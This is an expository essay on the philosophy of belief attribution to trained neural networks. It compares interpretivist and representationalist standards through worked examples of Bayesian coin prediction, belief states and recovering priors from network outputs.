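# Interpretivist and representationalist standards for attributing beliefs to trained networks

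## Networks that behave like Bayesian reasoners, and two standards for belief

A Bayesian reasoner learns from evidence by assigning a probability to each hypothesis and, after each observation, shifting probability towards the hypotheses that made that observation likely. Bayes' rule determines the size of the shift. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, usually has no such rule built in. Yet networks trained across many related tasks can learn to predict and choose actions almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

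Whether such a network has beliefs about what it predicts depends on what belief requires, and philosophers of mind disagree about that. On one view, behaviour that fits Bayesian updating is enough, while on another, the network must also contain something that carries the updated probabilities and helps produce the output. The difference is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand.

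### A coin of unknown bias

A coin lands heads with probability θ, which could be anything between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, every value is equally plausible, so the starting distribution, called the *prior*, is uniform. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,1), a member of the Beta family. The density of Beta(a,b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

The coin lands heads, tails, heads. A coin with bias θ produces that sequence with probability θ × (1−θ) × θ, or θ²(1−θ). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Since the prior is flat, this gives 12θ²(1−θ), which is Beta(3,2). This is the *posterior*, the reasoner's probability distribution over the unknown quantity after taking the evidence into account. It peaks at 2/3, the observed share of heads, but it is still wide, with a standard deviation of 0.2,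 because three tosses are little evidence.

To predict the fourth toss, the reasoner averages θ over the posterior:

∫ θ × 12θ²(1−θ) dθ = 12 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 3/5

This average is the *posterior predictive*, the probability of the next observation averaged over the posterior. It is lower than 2/3 because the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is Beta(h+1, t+1) and the probability of heads next is (h+1)/(h+t+2). The predictions for this sequence are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5.

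Only the two counts enter the formula, so heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads also lead to Beta(3,2). A summary of the history that keeps everything needed for optimal prediction or action is a *sufficient statistic*, and it is *minimal* if it keeps nothing more. The two counts are a minimal sufficient statistic for the coin. The complete list of tosses is sufficient but not minimal, because it also records their order. The prediction 3/5 alone is not sufficient, because it omits how much evidence supports it. A reasoner who had seen 29 heads and 19 tails would also predict 3/5, but one more head would raise that prediction only to about 0.61, whereas after three tosses it would raise it to 2/3.

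How much a minimal summary must keep depends on the prior. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works through a case with only two hypotheses, equally likely at the start. The symbol A has probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, and B has the remaining probability. After A, A, B the first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.8, so the probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each A multiplies the odds by four and each B divides them by four, so the reasoner needs only the difference between the counts, and a single A gives the same posterior as A, A, B. The difference is not enough for the coin with a uniform prior, where the probability of another head is 2/3 after one head but 3/5 after two heads and a tail. What a network should keep from its input therefore depends on the distribution its tasks come from.

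### Training across many tasks

The training method is *memory-based meta-learning*. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews it as a way of building systems that adapt quickly to any task in a given class. In the coin example, the training program draws θ from the uniform prior and uses it to generate a sequence of, say, twenty tosses. The network receives the tosses one at a time and outputs a probability of heads before each one. The program scores these outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats the process with a new coin for a very large number of episodes. The network never receives θ, and its memory is reset for each coin, so the tosses so far are its only information about the current coin.

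After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network still adapts to each new coin through its memory of the current sequence. Two processes might therefore be called learning, a slow one that changes the weights across thousands of coins and a fast one that changes only the memory within a single episode. The fast process is the one that resembles Bayesian updating. A *meta-learned agent* is a network trained this way, whether it acts or only predicts.

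For networks that act, the program replaces the prediction score with a reward. The usual example is the bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates and must weigh trying an arm to learn about it against using the arm that has paid best so far. When each pull either pays or does not, the sufficient statistic is again a set of counts, here the number of successes and failures for each arm. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks and found that they behaved virtually indistinguishably from the exact Bayesian solutions.

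An agent is *Bayes-optimal* if it achieves the best possible expected score for the distribution its tasks come from, so the optimal prediction depends on that distribution. Suppose the training coins had mostly been close to fair, with a prior of Beta(10,10). The optimal prediction after heads, tails, heads would then be 12/23, or about 0.52. A network that gave this answer would be doing its own task perfectly, but anyone who tested it against the uniform prior would think it updated too slowly.

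### Why training on log loss favours the posterior predictive

In prediction tasks the usual score is the log loss: if the network gave probability q to what then happened, it incurs a loss of −log q. Confident mistakes cost a great deal. Consider all the training episodes that open with heads, tails, heads, and let p be the share of them in which the next toss is heads. A network that outputs q after this opening has an average loss there of

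L(q) = −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q)

The derivative, −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), is zero only when q = p, and that point is the minimum. As calculated above, the biases of the coins that produce heads, tails, heads follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, so on average these coins land heads 3/5 of the time. The output with the lowest loss is therefore 3/5, even though no step of the training computes a posterior. A network that answered with the observed frequency, 2/3, would incur an average loss of 0.683 instead of 0.673 (in natural logarithms). The difference is small, but it recurs in every episode with that opening, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

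The same reasoning covers any history and any number of possible outcomes. The average loss after a given history splits into two terms. One is the entropy of the true distribution of the next observation, a measure of how unpredictable that observation is, and no choice of weights affects it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's distribution lies from the true one, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. The true distribution of the next observation x after history k is

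p(x | k) = ∫ p(x | θ, k) p(θ | k) dθ

which is the posterior predictive by definition. The loss for a complete sequence is a sum of such terms, so a network that matches the posterior predictive after every history minimises the total. Ortega and colleagues set this argument out for meta-learning in general. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give a compact version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and use a transformer trained on coins with a Beta(1,1) prior as their first illustration. They add that the result holds only in an idealised limit of sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. A real network reaches some approximation of it.

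Most of the philosophical difficulty arises because the loss depends only on the outputs. Over twenty tosses, a predictor faces 1,048,575 possible histories, counting the empty one. It can achieve the minimum loss by storing a table with a separate entry for each history, or by counting heads and tails, which requires only 210 distinct combinations, and applying the formula. Both methods produce the same numbers and incur the same loss, so the log-loss argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not force a network's states to be minimal, and they write of trained networks behaving "as if" they were Bayesian. The size of a network and the method of training may well favour compact solutions, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

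### Networks as state machines

To ask what goes on behind the outputs, one needs a description of the network that includes its insides. Recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each step to the next, have a convenient one. Write m for this memory and x for the incoming item. With its weights fixed, the network computes two functions:

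output = f(x, m)  
new memory = g(x, m)

These and a fixed starting memory define a *state machine*, which consists of a set of states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for producing outputs. A state machine whose output depends on both the state and the incoming item is called a Mealy machine. Mikulik and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal policy has the same form. Its transition rule maintains a sufficient statistic, and its output rule turns that statistic into the best prediction or action.

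The ideal coin predictor is a machine whose states are pairs of counts, one for heads and one for tails. It starts at (0,0), and each toss adds one to the matching count. After one head and one tail it is at (1,1). If the third toss is heads, it moves to (2,1) and outputs 3/5 as the probability that the next toss is heads. Ortega and colleagues draw this machine as a diagram in which the paths for heads-tails and tails-heads meet at a single state. In a trained network the states are lists of numbers, and the two paths need not meet. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that in practice heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which lead to one state in the Bayesian machine, may lead to two in the network, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards merging them. Such a network would have a sufficient statistic that is not minimal, but its predictions could still be perfect.

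Transformers fit the description less neatly. A transformer can draw on the entire sequence for each new prediction, rather than only on a memory carried forward from earlier steps. The closest thing to a state is the set of activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. Researchers who look for a posterior inside a transformer look in these activations, but they have to remember that the network can still access the raw history.

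### Hidden variables and belief states

Predicting the coin is an unusually simple task, because the coin's bias never changes and the predictor's outputs don't affect the tosses. In many tasks, the hidden part of the situation changes over time, and the agent's actions affect both what happens and what the agent finds out. The standard model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, the probability T of moving from one hidden state to another under each action, the probability O of each observation given the hidden state, a reward for each combination of state and action, and a factor that discounts later rewards.

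In such a task the *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden variables given the history so far. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, write its update after action a and observation o as

b′(s′) = η × O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the old hidden states s. Reading from the right, the old belief b passes through the transition probabilities to give a forecast of the new hidden state s′, the likelihood of the observation reweights that forecast, and the constant η rescales the result so that it sums to 1.

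One task Kuo and colleagues use is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the treasure's door gains 10. The agent may also give up 1 point to listen, which provides an unreliable clue. Suppose the clue is right 80 per cent of the time and the tiger stays where it is. After one sound from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.8, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, much worse than losing 1 point to listen again. After a second sound from the left, the belief is 16/17, about 0.94, and the expected value rises to about +3.5. An agent that recorded only "the tiger is probably on the left" would have no basis for acting differently after two sounds than after one.

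Kuo and colleagues describe the belief state as the minimal sufficient statistic of the history. This is strictly true only if every difference between belief states can matter for predicting some later observation or reward; otherwise, a coarser summary would be enough. For the coin, the hidden state is θ and the belief state is Beta(h+1, t+1), which the counts h and t fully specify. Kuo and colleagues also observe that networks can act close to optimally without forming such compact belief states.

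### The two standards

"Belief" in these examples means a degree of belief about a task variable, such as the bias of a coin or the position of a tiger. Philosophers more often mean the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, which is chiefly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) treats it. One traditional sign of this attitude is a readiness to assent to a sentence that expresses the proposition. Much of the work on language models stays close to this philosophical meaning. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) tie a model's degrees of belief to its assent, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for finding beliefs inside such models. A coin predictor has no sentences to assent to, but the correct posterior is known exactly, so one can check both its outputs and its internal states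 against that posterior.

On the *interpretivist standard*, a system has a belief if attributing that belief is part of a good interpretation of its behaviour. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. An interpreter takes the "intentional stance" towards a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it and predicting that it will act rationally given them. For Dennett, having a belief consists in behaving in a pattern that this method captures well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the position as one on which it is not directly relevant whether the system has internal states of a particular kind. Suppose a network outputs 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5 on the example sequence and matches the Bayesian formula equally well on every other sequence. An interpreter can then predict all its outputs from the short description that it has a uniform prior,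 updates by Bayes' rule and aims to predict accurately. On the interpretivist standard, this is a strong case for saying that the network's degrees of belief about the coin after three tosses are those of Beta(3,2). In the current debate over language models, Friedman and Duede (2026) defend the approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that methods which match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile and that interpretation should rest on behaviour.

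The *representational standard* is stricter, requiring an internal state that carries the relevant information and plays the role of belief in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein trace the requirement that the state carry information about the world to Fred Dretske and his successors, and the requirement that it be causally effective to theories in the tradition of Jerry Fodor. In the coin example, the network's memory after heads, tails, heads must carry Beta(3,2) or something equivalent, such as the two counts, and the network must produce its output of 3/5 through that state. An experimenter could test this by replacing the state with the one that normally follows tails, heads, tails. The output should then drop to 2/5.

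The two standards can disagree about the counting predictor and the table. Both give the same outputs for every history of up to nineteen tosses, so an interpretivist who looks only at those outputs has no reason to attribute a belief to one and not the other. A representationalist can attribute a belief more easily to the counting predictor, because its counts determine the posterior and its output depends on them. The table's machine stores the sequence heads-tails-heads and finds the row with that label, where the entry is 3/5. The stored sequence carries enough information for anyone who knows Bayes' rule to work out the posterior, Beta(3,2), but the machine never does this. The rows for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads also contain the same number, but the machine has no shared state that would explain why.

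Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the relevant mistake the "readout fallacy". The raw input is trivially a sufficient statistic, so a powerful enough decoder can extract the posterior from any network that merely passes its input along. They therefore require the state to be minimal as well as sufficient. In networks trained on simple estimation tasks, they found that the hidden layers recoded the inputs without compressing them to the posterior. The lookup table fails the same test, but a representationalist who did not require minimality might still accept it. People who agree that internal states matter can therefore disagree about the table, depending on how they define "carries" and "plays the role of belief".

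Outputs are weaker evidence of belief when they are coarse. If the predictor only had to call heads or tails, then after heads, tails, heads, a system that put the probability of heads at 9/10 would make the same call as one that put it at 3/5, because both estimates are above one half. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) notes that incorrect beliefs can lead a language model to the same policy as correct ones, and so examines the hidden states separately from the choices. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, also alter the internal states directly to see whether the outputs change as Bayes' rule predicts.

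## The interpretivist standard, on which explaining behaviour well is enough for belief

A person playing chess against a computer can predict its next move by tracing the electrical signals through its hardware, by following the instructions in its program, or by asking what a player who knows the position and wants to win would do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called these approaches the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. The best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the instructions, but opponents who assumed that the machine would pick a good move were right often enough for the method to be useful.

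In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but he left open whether such a system really has any. The interpretivist standard rests on his stronger claim in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Observers may choose whether to use the strategy, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact about the system.

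### Dennett's procedure

The interpreter first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The interpreter then predicts that the agent will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another ought to believe that they are where it sees them, and it ought to want food and safety, so the interpreter predicts that it will go to the cheese. This prediction requires no knowledge of the mouse's brain or training.

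Most of the work is in assigning the beliefs, and Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. He admits that the rule attributes slightly too much, since creatures forget things, and that it misses false beliefs. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. Someone may wrongly believe a rumour, for example, because they rightly believe that a clever friend told it to them. Dennett concludes that believers mostly believe truths. Even if the Greek philosopher Democritus had been wrong about all of physics, he would have been right about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

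The interpreter starts by assuming that the agent is fully rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and then assumes less rationality where the behaviour requires it. When a prediction fails, people usually look for missing information or different goals before they question the agent's rationality as a whole.

So much room for adjustment makes the procedure look too easy to satisfy. Dennett himself raises this problem, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them lets us predict nothing new.

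### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, turned this idea about predictive gain into a general criterion. He describes a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot always takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter message can give the pattern, "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" and so on, and then list the dots that break it. The saving shrinks as the number of exceptions grows, and it disappears in a random picture. A pattern is real by this criterion if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

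Descriptions in terms of belief and desire can save far more than this. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange roughly ten trillion cells into a working computer and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move. The second method takes far less work, but it will sometimes fail because the chess program may be imperfect or stray cells may disrupt the machine.

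One objection is that attributing beliefs saves effort only for observers who cannot predict behaviour from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this to Dennett by imagining Martians so intelligent that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than engineers need to attribute them to thermostats, so whether people have beliefs seems to depend on the observer. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market will be the same. The Martians could calculate each case, but they would not see what the cases have in common unless they also saw the broker as placing an order.

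The criterion applies to behaviour and requires no matching pattern inside the system. Jerry Fodor, whose theory underlies part of the representational standard, thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour reflects structures in the brain. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce the pattern even if none of them contains it. He thought some version of Fodor's hypothesis was probably true of people, but he treated it as a separate empirical claim, which one can doubt without doubting that people have beliefs.

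### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

Dennett's rule that one should attribute the beliefs a system ought to have is a form of the *principle of charity*. In the version associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly coherent, because otherwise the interpreter can't work out what the speaker's words mean. David Lewis's 1974 reply to Davidson separates two principles. Lewis uses "charity" for the principle that connects evidence to belief, on which the interpreter should attribute the beliefs that someone with the subject's evidence ought to have. He uses "rationalization" for the principle that connects belief to action, on which the attributed beliefs and desires should give the subject good reasons for what it does. When the coin predictor has seen heads, tails, heads, charity tells us to attribute the posterior Beta(3,2),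 and rationalization requires that this posterior give the predictor good reason to output 3/5.

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter, like Dennett's, has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about the person. Lewis's interpreter can therefore use facts about internal mechanisms to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. Chalmers thinks that programmes restricted to behaviour have gradually lost favour, and he proposes a "computational" version for AI, in which the interpreter may use a network's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs.

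Davidson also tied belief more closely to language than Dennett did. His interpreter has to work out at the same time what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and he argued elsewhere that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to mice and even clams. A network that only outputs probabilities might therefore meet Dennett's standard but could not meet Davidson's. They also differed over cases where two interpretations of one person work equally well. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett thought they could lead to different predictions about what the person will do next and still be equally successful in the long run, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

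### The procedure applied to the coin predictor

For the coin-predicting network, each step has a definite answer. Its purpose is to minimise log loss. In its world, coin biases are drawn from a uniform distribution and the tosses are the only evidence. The network therefore ought to hold the Bayesian posterior after every toss, so the interpreter predicts an output of 3/5 after heads, tails, heads.

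Unlike the story about the lectern, this prediction can be made before anyone has seen the network's outputs. If it failed, and the output after those three tosses were 12/23, the interpreter would try a different prior rather than conclude that the network is irrational. They would find that Beta(10,10) fits, then test the new attribution on other sequences.

For a simple recurrent network whose memory consists of 32 numbers, each of which depends on all 32 from the step before, tracing the weights takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 multiplications per toss for the memory alone, or about 20,000 over twenty tosses. The interpreter keeps two counts and does one division. The interpreter's description is also shorter. Recording the network's output for each of the 1,048,575 possible histories, at ten bits per output, would take about ten million bits. The 1,024 weights take up about 33,000 bits at ordinary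 precision, so they are already a compressed description of the behaviour, but the statement that the network has a uniform prior, updates by Bayes' rule and aims at low log loss is much shorter. That statement would also fit a second network trained from different random starting weights, even if the numbers inside the two had little in common, much as one description covers the stockbroker's many ways of placing the same order.

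A description from the design stance makes the saving look less impressive. The rule "add one to each count, then divide the figure for heads by the total" gives the same predictions in about as many words, without mentioning beliefs or goals. An interpretivist can answer that this rule works only for one prior and one kind of output, while the assumption of rationality generates a different rule for a different prior. For an agent that plays slot machines, the best choice depends on the posterior for every machine and on how many pulls remain, and usually no rule that simple exists. The case for attributing beliefs because they predict better than any alternative is therefore stronger for a meta-learned agent on a bandit task like this than for the coin predictor.

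### Thermostats and added conditions

The usual objection to the standard is that it attributes beliefs to very simple devices. One can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and believes that switching on the boiler will help. If successful prediction is enough for belief, the thermostat has beliefs, and many philosophers think this refutes the standard.

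Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs by this standard, but only minimal ones. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so the most one can attribute to it is a belief that some A is too F. With a different sensor and switch attached, the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without reorganisation, and its states come to be about heat and its room in particular. He finds no point between thermostat and person at which real belief begins, only differences of degree, though very large ones.

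By this measure the coin predictor is close to the thermostat. Its inputs are a string of two symbols, which could equally stand for wet and dry days or for sound and faulty machine parts. An interpreter can attribute to it a finely graded opinion about how often one symbol will occur, but that opinion is about a coin only because the predictor is connected to one. An interpreter could attribute richer beliefs to an agent that had to use the same information for several purposes in an environment it could explore.

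Another response to the thermostat is to add a condition. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the philosopher William Child's distinction between *pure interpretationism*, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them, and *supplemented interpretationism*, on which it is sufficient only if some background condition also holds. They note that some pure versions may imply that thermometers have beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) strengthens this worry, since in its formal framework every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count Dennett as a supplemented interpretationist, whose condition is that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

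Jonathan Bennett discusses a different addition, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. But we can explain them all together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat's behaviour already has a single mechanical explanation, so attributing beliefs to it unites nothing.

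Conditions like these weaken the claim that behaviour alone is enough, because judging whether a mechanical explanation would do as well as one in terms of belief requires knowing the mechanism. If the coin predictor turned out to contain two simple counters, an engineer's account would be as short and accurate as the interpreter's. A supplemented interpretationist would then have some reason to withdraw the attribution, but a pure interpretationist would not. The lookup table from the coin example is a harder test, and the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of that kind to argue against purely behavioural standards in general.

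### Language models and quasi-beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretivism to "language agents", which combine a language model with stored memories and plans. In one simulated town, such an agent had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, and little besides that goal connects its many conversations. They conclude that interpretivist theories imply that these agents have beliefs and desires, and that many versions imply the same about simpler systems with no language. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues instead that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

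Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a genuine belief. This allows us to use the interpretivist method without accepting the disputed claim that such behaviour is enough for genuine belief. The coin predictor clearly has quasi-beliefs, and the dispute between the two standards is about whether genuine belief requires anything more. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the question of genuine belief cannot stay open for ever. One could credit ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel to Congdon like one of degree.

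Language models also raise a difficulty that the coin predictor does not. Developers train them to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could also explain why they behave as if they had minds, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out. The coin predictor had no believer to copy. It learned from coin tosses, and it agrees with Bayes' rule because it was trained to predict them well.

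### What Bayes-consistent behaviour requires

The interpretivist case depends on what a network would do in circumstances that may never arise, so a short record of good behaviour is weak support. A machine that printed 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5 whatever the coin did would match the ideal reasoner's predictions if the coin landed heads, tails, heads. It would fail if the first toss landed tails, because the second prediction should then be 1/3. In their framework, McGregor and colleagues assume that the interpreter knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, not only the one observed.

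Let p(k) be the posterior predictive probability of heads after history k, and q(k) the network's output. With the prior fixed in advance, the network's behaviour is *Bayes-consistent* if

q(k) = p(k) for every history k that has a probability above zero under the prior

The restriction is needed because Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event with zero prior probability. If the prior allowed only two-headed and two-tailed coins, for example, there would be no correct prediction after one head and one tail. One must also fix the prior first, because almost any set of predictions fits some prior over whole sequences. For a real network, one has to allow a small error, such as 0.01, and require the predictions to stay within it after every history.

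A good average score does not guarantee this. The expected loss above the minimum, for a complete episode, is

Σ P(k) × D(k)

where P(k) is the probability of history k and D(k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence after it. Rare histories contribute so little that the sum can be tiny while some predictions are badly wrong. Consider nineteen tosses that alternate strictly, starting with heads. Under the uniform prior this exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,847,560, and the correct next prediction is 11/21, or about 0.52. A network that output 0.99 there, perhaps because it had picked up a rule about alternation, would be wildly overconfident. The divergence is about 1.5, so the error would add less than a millionth to its expected loss per episode, and no ordinary measurement of its score would reveal it.

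A researcher can check every history of twenty tosses, but there are about 10³⁰ histories of a hundred tosses, so the researcher has to choose which ones to try. Sequences that were rare in training, such as long alternations and sudden reversals after a run of heads, are a better test than random draws from the training distribution, because training did the least to correct the network's errors on them.

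## How much of a belief behaviour can fix

Suppose a researcher could check the coin predictor on every possible history and found that it always matched the Bayesian formula. The interpreter would then attribute a uniform prior to it. If the histories can be of any length, a theorem in probability guarantees that no other prior fits the same outputs for a network that only predicts. For an agent that chooses actions, behaviour narrows down the possible beliefs far less, because the interpreter also has to work out what the agent wants.

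### What a complete set of predictions determines

A network that predicts one toss at a time also assigns a probability to every sequence, which is the product of its predictions. The ideal coin predictor gives heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. A process is *exchangeable* if reordering a sequence never changes its probability, however long the sequence is.

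Tosses of a coin with an unknown but constant bias are exchangeable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias came from some prior π. The probability of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is then

∫ θ^h (1−θ)^t π(dθ)

and only one prior gives the right value for every sequence. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states the theorem in this form, with a unique prior, and adds that it applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own predictions are exchangeable.

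Runs of heads show why only one prior fits the predictions. The probability that the first k tosses all land heads is the average of θ^k under the prior, which statisticians call the prior's kth *moment*. For the uniform prior, the moments are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The full list of moments determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so anyone who knew all the predictions could work out the prior.

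A reasoner with a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads and one who is certain that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. After one head, the first reasoner moves to 2/3 and the second stays at 1/2, because their priors have the same first moment, 1/2, but different second moments, 1/3 and 1/4. The first prediction therefore reveals only the mean of the prior, while the reasoner's uncertainty affects how later predictions change.

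The theorem requires infinite sequences. Someone who is sure that two tosses will produce exactly one head can consider heads-tails and tails-heads equally likely, but no prior over the coin's bias θ can represent this belief. The average of θ would have to be 1/2 while the average of θ² was zero, which is impossible.

### What twenty tosses leave open

Predictions about n tosses depend only on the first n moments of the prior, because the probability of each sequence given θ is a polynomial in θ of degree n. Behaviour over twenty tosses therefore fixes the first twenty moments of the prior and nothing else about it.

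Very different priors can have the same first few moments. Suppose one reasoner has a uniform prior over the coin's bias, while another is certain that the bias is either 0.211 or 0.789 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12) and thinks the two equally likely. Their priors have the same first three moments, so the reasoners agree about the first three tosses whatever happens. If the tosses land heads, tails, heads, both reasoners give heads a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, then 1/2. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss, when the uniform prior gives 3/5 and the other gives 2/3. By then the first reasoner's posterior is spread across the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the second has put 79 per cent of the probability on a bias of 0.789.

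For longer sequences the rival prior needs more points, but not many. Eleven suitably weighted biases, called Gauss–Legendre points, reproduce the first 21 moments of the uniform prior. A predictor with this eleven-point prior would make the same predictions as the uniform one after every history of up to twenty tosses, and their predictions for the twenty-second toss would differ by less than a millionth.

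The training history does not distinguish the two priors either. If every training episode has twenty tosses, coins drawn from the eleven-point prior produce exactly the same distribution of episodes as coins drawn from the uniform prior, however many episodes there are. An interpreter can still prefer the uniform prior because it is simpler to describe, or can attribute only what the two priors have in common.

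### Recovering a posterior from a network's own continuations

Aswadi and colleagues use this link between predictions and priors to recover a trained transformer's prior and posterior from its outputs alone. Their method, *predictive Monte Carlo*, comes from Bayesian statistics and has three steps.

1. Give the network a sequence of observed tosses. Draw the next toss at random with the probability the network outputs, add it to the sequence, and repeat this several hundred times.
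2. Compute the hidden quantity from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
3. Repeat the whole procedure many times from the same starting sequence and collect the results.

The results vary because early draws influence later predictions. If the first few simulated tosses land heads, the network raises its probability of heads, more heads tend to follow, and the share of heads settles at a high value. Another rollout from the same starting point may settle much lower. When the predictions are exchangeable, continuing the sequence this way is equivalent to drawing a bias from the posterior and then tossing a coin with that bias. The collected shares are therefore approximate draws from the posterior, or from the prior if the starting sequence was empty.

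Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. They gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads, for which Bayes' rule gives Beta(6,28), with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. They then generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 more tosses each, and the shares of heads closely followed Beta(6,28). When the rollouts started with no earlier tosses, the shares closely followed the uniform prior. Stopping after 450 tosses makes little difference here, since an exact Bayesian predictor put through the same procedure would produce shares with a standard deviation of 0.062.

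They went on to three families of tasks with more complicated hidden quantities.

| Task family | Hidden quantity | Starting sequence | Observations added per rollout | Rollouts per starting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Proportions of 12 kinds of ball | 16 draws | 239 | 100 |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | 8 input-output pairs | 56 | 100 |
| Markov chains | Transition probabilities between 10 states | 8 states | 400 | 128 |

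The training tasks came from a small fixed set, for example eight urns, eight regression problems or four Markov chains, so the correct prior was concentrated on those few tasks. In all three families the recovered prior matched it. When the starting sequence came from one of the training tasks, the recovered posterior also matched the correct one, although less closely for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that this is because a transition table has 90 free parameters and the network was small. (With larger training sets, the recovered posteriors moved away from the training tasks and towards the wider distribution those tasks came from.)

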